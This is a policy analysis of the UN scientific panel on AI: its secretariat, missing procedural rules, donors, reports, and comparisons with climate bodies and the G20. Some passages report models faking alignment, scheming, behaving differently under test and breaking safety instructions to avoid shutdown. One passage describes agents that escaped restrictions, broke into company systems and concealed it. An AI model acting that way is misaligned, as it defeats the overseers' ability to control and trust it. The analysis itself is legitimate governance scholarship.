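Governments were also wary of the UN itself. Oweke describes agencies competing for shrinking donor funds and lobbying governments to expand their own roles at one another's expense. Negotiators wanted the UN to provide administrative help and stay out of the content. They did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, so the resolution asked Guterres to draw on the whole UN system.

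That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists the office's head as coordinator and its staff as responsible for logistics, fundraising and communications. Nine rapporteurs come from five other parts of the UN, including UNESCO and ITU. Three people from the UN University help with drafting and answer to the panel for what they write. The panel states that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. This arrangement seems to protect the text reasonably well, but the office that governments had hoped to keep at a distance is raising the panel's money.

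Competition among UN agencies continued after the resolution. On the day the panel published its first report, ITU and others announced a separate AI for Good Global Commission. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) names Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff, as the commission's co-chairs. ITU's secretary-general is its permanent vice-chair.

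### The missing rules of procedure

Resolution 79/325 does not set out how the panel should draft and review its reports, take decisions or deal with members who disagree. It also doesn't say who should write such rules. According to Oweke, governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides such matters.

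Britain raised the problem at the February vote. Its representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

In the preliminary report, the members say they broadly agree with the findings, though nobody has to endorse every point. They report one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and say wider consultation with outside experts is still to come. They don't explain how they settled disputes, so a reader can't tell whether a sentence reflects the view of all 40 members or of the few who specialise in its subject.

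Leaving out the rules helped the panel publish its first report ten months after the Assembly created it, since governments might have argued over them for a year or more. But a body without published rules has little to point to when a government or company dislikes a finding and calls the process unfair.

### The preliminary report

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to meet in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report covers seven areas, including science, the economy, children's safety and human rights, so loss of control takes up only a small part of it.

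The members wrote that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that the risk grows as developers give agents more freedom to act. They listed three problems that present oversight does not handle well: a model may pretend to share its developers' aims during training, scheme towards goals of its own, or behave differently when it recognises a test. In laboratory experiments, models had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

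The members were also worried about AI doing AI research. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave less time to find out whether each new system is safe. The members did not estimate how likely a serious loss of control is.

Some of the evidence for these statements is thin. The paragraph on loss of control cites no studies. Elsewhere, the panel cites a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for its claim that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped. That paper explains well why the problem is hard, but it cannot show what methods existed in 2026. The claim may well be right, and the panel could have supported it with much newer work.

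The report also shows signs of haste. According to the summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60 per cent, the starting year is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States. The Global Partnership on AI appears as the "general purpose AI partnership", presumably because GPAI is also short for "general purpose AI".

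The central theme is what the members call an evidence dilemma. Governments that make rules early have little evidence to base them on, while those that wait for firm proof may miss the chance to prevent harm. Tolba made much the same argument about the ozone layer in 1985. The dilemma is worse for AI because companies hold so much of the evidence. The members found that developers largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

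The panel relied on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for the dilemma and for this point about testing. Bengio leads both projects, and Balaraman Ravindran of India took part in both. The same warning in the two reports therefore does not amount to two independent findings.

The members did not always keep to their non-prescriptive mandate. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems and that agentic AI "demands action". They also called a UN platform for talks between companies, governments and scientists a promising option. These proposals may be sensible, but they go beyond reviewing research, and the last would give the UN, the panel's parent organisation, a larger role. Guterres went further when he presented the findings, urging leaders to act together and without delay, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary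 report on AI governance* (2026).

Governments have not had to respond to any of this formally. At each dialogue, two co-chairs appointed by the Assembly's president write a summary of the discussion. Only the co-chairs of the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have to seek agreement among governments on priorities. The panel's next annual report is due in time for that dialogue.

### The September brief

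On 21 September 2026, as heads of government gathered in New York, the panel released its first thematic brief, about an incident between May and July. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing had got past restrictions and broken into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the individual steps.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory experiment. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its graver lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that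 adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

Better passwords and firewalls would address the first of the two lessons, but they might not be enough for the second, because an agent that understands its safeguards can plan around them. The panel therefore concluded that people's success in stopping this incident did not guarantee that they would keep control of more capable agents.

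The brief defines loss of control more broadly than Bengio's other report does. Its definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if they regain control later. An episode of a few days could therefore count, which makes the subject easier to study but also makes it easier to confuse a contained failure with a catastrophe. The panel tried to prevent this confusion by separating what had happened from what might happen. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its summary of the brief, says that the panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel also made no recommendations, though it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might copy.

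The panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. It did not conduct its own investigation of the incident. Its mandate is to review existing work, and it has no power to demand records. It produced the brief within about two months of the last events. Oweke had pointed out in June that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel published this one as an unedited advance version.

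### Salvaggio on the definition of AI

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the preliminary report's definition of AI. He compares it with three earlier ones and finds that the people who build AI have gradually disappeared from the definitions.

| Definition | Objectives | Designers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
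| OECD, revised 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | No mention |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | "Designed to operate" returns |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention | No mention; systems "perceive, learn and act" |

Salvaggio thinks the wording matters because governments everywhere will refer to the report. If the definition presents AI as acting by itself, policies based on that definition may neglect the companies that decided how the AI should act. He also objects to the phrase "learn from experience", which makes a machine's data sound like a person's life. He blames the wording on Bengio's concern with existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse. In his view, such warnings work as free advertising for the companies because they make the products seem enormously powerful.

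The panel does not seem to have answered Salvaggio directly, but its report contains part of a reply. Its members wrote that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. He considers it inconsistent with the definition, but the rest of the report contains plenty of support for holding companies responsible.

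There is also a good reason not to return to the 2019 wording. Part of the concern about machine intelligence is that a trained system will pursue a goal nobody gave it, and a definition that requires "human-defined" objectives would exclude such a system. But the panel could have mentioned developers and still allowed for unintended goals, as the EU's definition does, so Salvaggio is right that the omission was avoidable. The claim about advertising is weaker. Companies may well profit from a warning, but that doesn't affect whether it is true, and the September brief blamed OpenAI's incident on neglected security and current training methods, which is unflattering.

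### Members from technology companies, and the donors

By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. He doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, and notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

The case for including such people is that companies do most of the leading work. By the panel's figures, 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, so a panel of academics alone would know less about how developers train and test them. No company can have more than two members, and the four cannot outvote the other 36. The first report also contains findings that the firms probably would not have chosen, such as that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Even so, a member can change the text by persuading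 colleagues to drop a sentence, which needs no vote, and without published rules nobody outside the panel would find out.

A later complaint concerned the panel's donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel depends on donors because the Assembly gave it no new budget. In its preliminary report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Resolution 79/325 requires the UN to make such contributions public, but does not require anyone to publish the members' declarations of interest, which would help outsiders judge how serious these ties are.

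## How the AI bodies compare with the climate sequence

The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI have the same basic task as the climate bodies of the 1980s, which is to collect what researchers know and report it to governments. They differ from the climate bodies in who chooses the experts, who pays, and what governments must do with the result.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who pays | Who approves the text | How often it reports | Negotiation it feeds |
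|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villach conference, 1985 | UNEP, WMO and ICSU | The three sponsors | The participants | Once | None, though it suggested considering a treaty |
| AGGG, 1986–90 | The same three, two members each | No budget; an American foundation paid for its workshops | The scientists involved | No schedule | None |
| IPCC, since 1988 | Its Bureau, from nominations by governments and observers | Governments, through a trust fund | Governments, line by line for summaries | Every five to seven years | UN climate talks |
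| International AI Safety Report, since 2024 | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel | Mainly Britain | The experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | About once a year, plus short updates | None; it informs a series of AI summits |
| UN panel on AI, since 2026 | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | Donors | The members | Once a year, plus briefs | None; it informs a dialogue |

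### Which climate stage each AI body resembles

The International AI Safety Report most closely resembles the SCOPE study and the Villach conference that used it. In both cases independent scientists reviewed the research for a sponsor, and no government could block any of the text. Britain's role is roughly the one UNEP had in the early 1980s. But the Villach participants made recommendations, which Bengio's experts avoid, and the Villach sponsors had governing bodies that could act on them. WMO's congress took up greenhouse gases about nineteen months after Villach. Britain can present the AI report at a summit, but no standing assembly has to consider it.

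The UN panel falls between the AGGG and the IPCC. It has a mandate from the General Assembly, a defined task and a duty to report, all of which the AGGG lacked. But it shares two of the AGGG's weaknesses. It depends on donations, and no government has to agree to what it writes. Officials who had no say in the AGGG's work had little reason to defend it, and an industry ministry today has about as little reason to defend the UN panel.

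Despite this likeness, the American position makes it less likely that governments will replace the panel with something like the IPCC. The US Department of Energy complained that officials had not prepared the Villach conclusions, and creating an intergovernmental body met that complaint. The United States now objects to the UN dealing with AI governance at all, so giving governments a vote on the panel's text would not meet its objection.

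Climate scientists assessed the problem for years before governments responded, while the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned an AI assessment themselves. Bengio's experts therefore had an official audience from the start, but they had less settled science to present.

### The case for an "IPCC for AI"

In the *Financial Times* in October 2023, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They wanted independent experts to tell governments what AI could do and what was likely to come next. The European Union made a similar case at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline.

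Another argument is that poorer countries need such a body most, because a government without its own AI companies or testing institute must otherwise rely on what foreigners choose to tell it. António Guterres told AP that the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Uruguay's representative, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, asked for frameworks that guarantee their fair inclusion, according to the United Nations.

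The IPCC's experience suggests that places on a panel are not enough to ensure that developing countries participate fully, since they found it easier to send delegates than to supply authors. For AI, sending delegates may be harder. The AI panel has members from every region, but Zambia complained in November 2026 that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue.

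The third argument is that governments find it harder to dismiss findings they have accepted themselves. Agrawala thought the influence of scientific opinion on climate policy depended on who was advancing it and how they had reached it, as well as on its content. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations applies this to AI, but cautions that scientists who are completely isolated from governments may produce findings that policymakers consider irrelevant, while too much government involvement makes scientists lose credibility. He thinks the panel's success depends on finding a balance, and doesn't recommend copying the IPCC's procedure.

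Neither AI body offers this third advantage. Its value is easy to exaggerate, though, since in 2018 four governments refused to "welcome" an IPCC report two months after approving it.

### Speed

Oweke contrasts the UN panel's annual reports with the IPCC's cycle of six to seven years and the three years that the IPCC's biodiversity counterpart takes. The panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that continued for six years, the length would double at least ten times, increasing more than a thousandfold. An assessment that took as long as the IPCC's would therefore describe systems no longer in use.

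Annual reports reduce the problem, but at the same rates the tasks would still become about three to eight times longer between one report and the next. This is why both AI bodies also publish shorter papers. In July the panel was planning briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different ways of governing AI work, but the first one it released was about the OpenAI agents that had broken into other systems. An IPCC working group could hardly have changed its plans so quickly.

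Faster reporting leaves less time for checking. Oweke points out that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and the errors in the AI panel's preliminary report suggest that it needed more review. But the IPCC is slow partly because of governments, which are still arguing about when the seventh assessment should appear. An AI panel could spend several more months on outside review and still report every year.

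### Evidence held by companies and governments

Anyone with suitable instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but outsiders can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. Officials and experts who met in July at a forum co-organised by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, generally agreed that the world needed independent evaluators beyond the government safety institutes and more data on how people use AI, though they acknowledged obstacles to collecting that data.

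Guterres says the countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The companies may provide some help. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for independent evaluators to have complete access to the leading laboratories. That access would help a panel only if the evaluators could publish their findings.

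National security makes this harder. In June the Trump administration set up a classified process for deciding which advanced models count as "covered frontier models", whose developers can voluntarily give the government early access. Outside scientists may therefore not know which models officials consider most important. The UN panel avoids part of the problem by leaving out military uses, which probably made it easier for governments to accept. But the boundary between civilian and military uses will be hard to keep, because the same model can write a company's software and look for weaknesses in another country's.

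The nuclear winter study shows that scientists can assess a subject full of military secrets when the main steps depend on public knowledge, such as how much wood a city contains. Scientists have no comparable way to estimate what an unreleased AI model can do.

### What an AI panel should measure

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, proposed an expert commission partly modelled on the IPCC. It warned that such a commission would have relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI to draw on, and that fast progress made future abilities hard to predict. There is more research now, but governments and other groups still disagree about which questions matter most.

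Before the July dialogue, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that put building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. The computing bodies of the 1970s divided in much the same way. The IBI's member states asked for more computers, while academics in IFIP discussed the effects of having them.

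Climate assessors could disagree about crops or costs and still agree to estimate the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. AI assessors have no such central quantity. The closest is probably the length of task a model can complete, but that measures ability and is little help in judging whether people can control the model. The UN panel responded by covering many subjects in its report, which gives every government something it cares about, while the International AI Safety Report concentrates on risks. Having both seems better than asking one body to satisfy everyone.

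### The risk of relying on one forum

In *Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute doubts that a single intergovernmental forum is the right design. His example is the campaign for a new communication order, which also inspired the IBI's "informatics order". Developing countries pursued it through UNESCO until the United States and Britain left the agency, and the developing countries' complaints went unanswered. He argues that powerful countries and companies can lobby a single institution, discredit it and finally leave it, which is harder to do with many overlapping forums. He also wants a separate track for citizens, because technology companies are already well represented everywhere.

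The climate record supports him only in part. Having three sponsors helped the Villach conference, but the AGGG had the same three and faded away. The IPCC, meanwhile, has so far survived the departure of its most powerful member. A body with many committed members can apparently withstand a loss that would ruin a smaller one. Having many forums also lets each government choose the one most favorable to its position.

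China is already setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement for it in July 2026.

### Whether a negotiation exists to receive the assessments

No government is yet negotiating a general treaty on the control of advanced AI through the UN. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027.

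The panel's co-chairs refused to make policy recommendations at the first dialogue because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This was sensible, but it leaves the next step entirely to governments. Maria Ressa, one of the co-chairs, said that no country could deal with AI alone and wondered whether the UN's members would act (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

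In September the leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China supported them. France also arranged a session of the UN Security Council on malicious use of AI and loss of control over it, with Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the planned speakers. The council can impose obligations on all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto them.

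A vote in November showed how easily UN discussions of AI become disputes about procedure. Russia proposed a resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and addressing support for the panel and the dialogue. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The European Union objected that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before proper discussions had begun, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. The 57 votes were therefore not votes against the panel, which most of Europe had supported in February. Russia plans to bring the text to the full Assembly in December, according to the state news agency Sputnik.

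Climate had no treaty negotiation at this stage either. Its negotiators first met in February 1991, five years and four months after the Villach conference, and the same interval after the Bletchley summit would end in March 2029. However, climate already had a panel whose member governments were working together on possible responses, and AI has no such panel.

### The American position

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said AI was bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle its growth. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he also said the critics of AI were the same people who had warned about global warming, which he has repeatedly and falsely called a hoax.

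Supporters of an AI panel often recommend it by comparing it to the IPCC. The comparison may now hurt their case in Washington, since Trump ordered the United States out of the IPCC in January.

The administration cooperates with other countries on AI, but it prefers to choose which ones. At the February vote on the panel, its representative said it would work with "like-minded nations". In June it signed a joint statement with 34 other countries on the opportunities of AI. The White House adviser it sent to the July dialogue spoke about adoption and economic growth.

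The leading AI companies want more oversight than their government does. American fossil-fuel companies fought the IPCC in the 1990s, whereas Amodei has asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, also reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called fears about AI overblown. Company support could make a future agreement easier to enforce, but so far it has not changed the mind of the president, who criticised Amodei by name.

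American participation matters more for AI than for most subjects. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has another 15 per cent. An agreement that included neither country would leave out about 90 per cent of that computing power.

### The Manchester Compact

The closest thing to a negotiation on control is a British proposal for the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told the UN in September that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards, as Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported. He gave the plan a name and more detail before a committee of British MPs on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails"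 for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) gives November as the date of the Manchester summit. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business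 Quarter, 2026).

The rules on disclosure and independent checks would help scientific assessment most, because they would give a panel evidence that companies can now withhold. The guardrail on control is harder to apply. The UN panel found that people lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems, so an inspector could not yet certify that a developer had met that guardrail.

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a tight timetable. Brown had the advantage that banks had already failed and that governments had supervised them for generations.

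The G20 has nearly the opposite strengths to the UN. It brings together the countries with most of the computing power, but leaves out most of the developing countries that the UN panel was meant to include. It also works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. Burnham's announcement gives the work on standards to a British institute and does not mention the UN panel. Unless governments connect the panel to the G20, the panel will present its next annual report to a dialogue with no further sessions planned, while the G20 negotiates on the same subject with no formal duty to consider the report.
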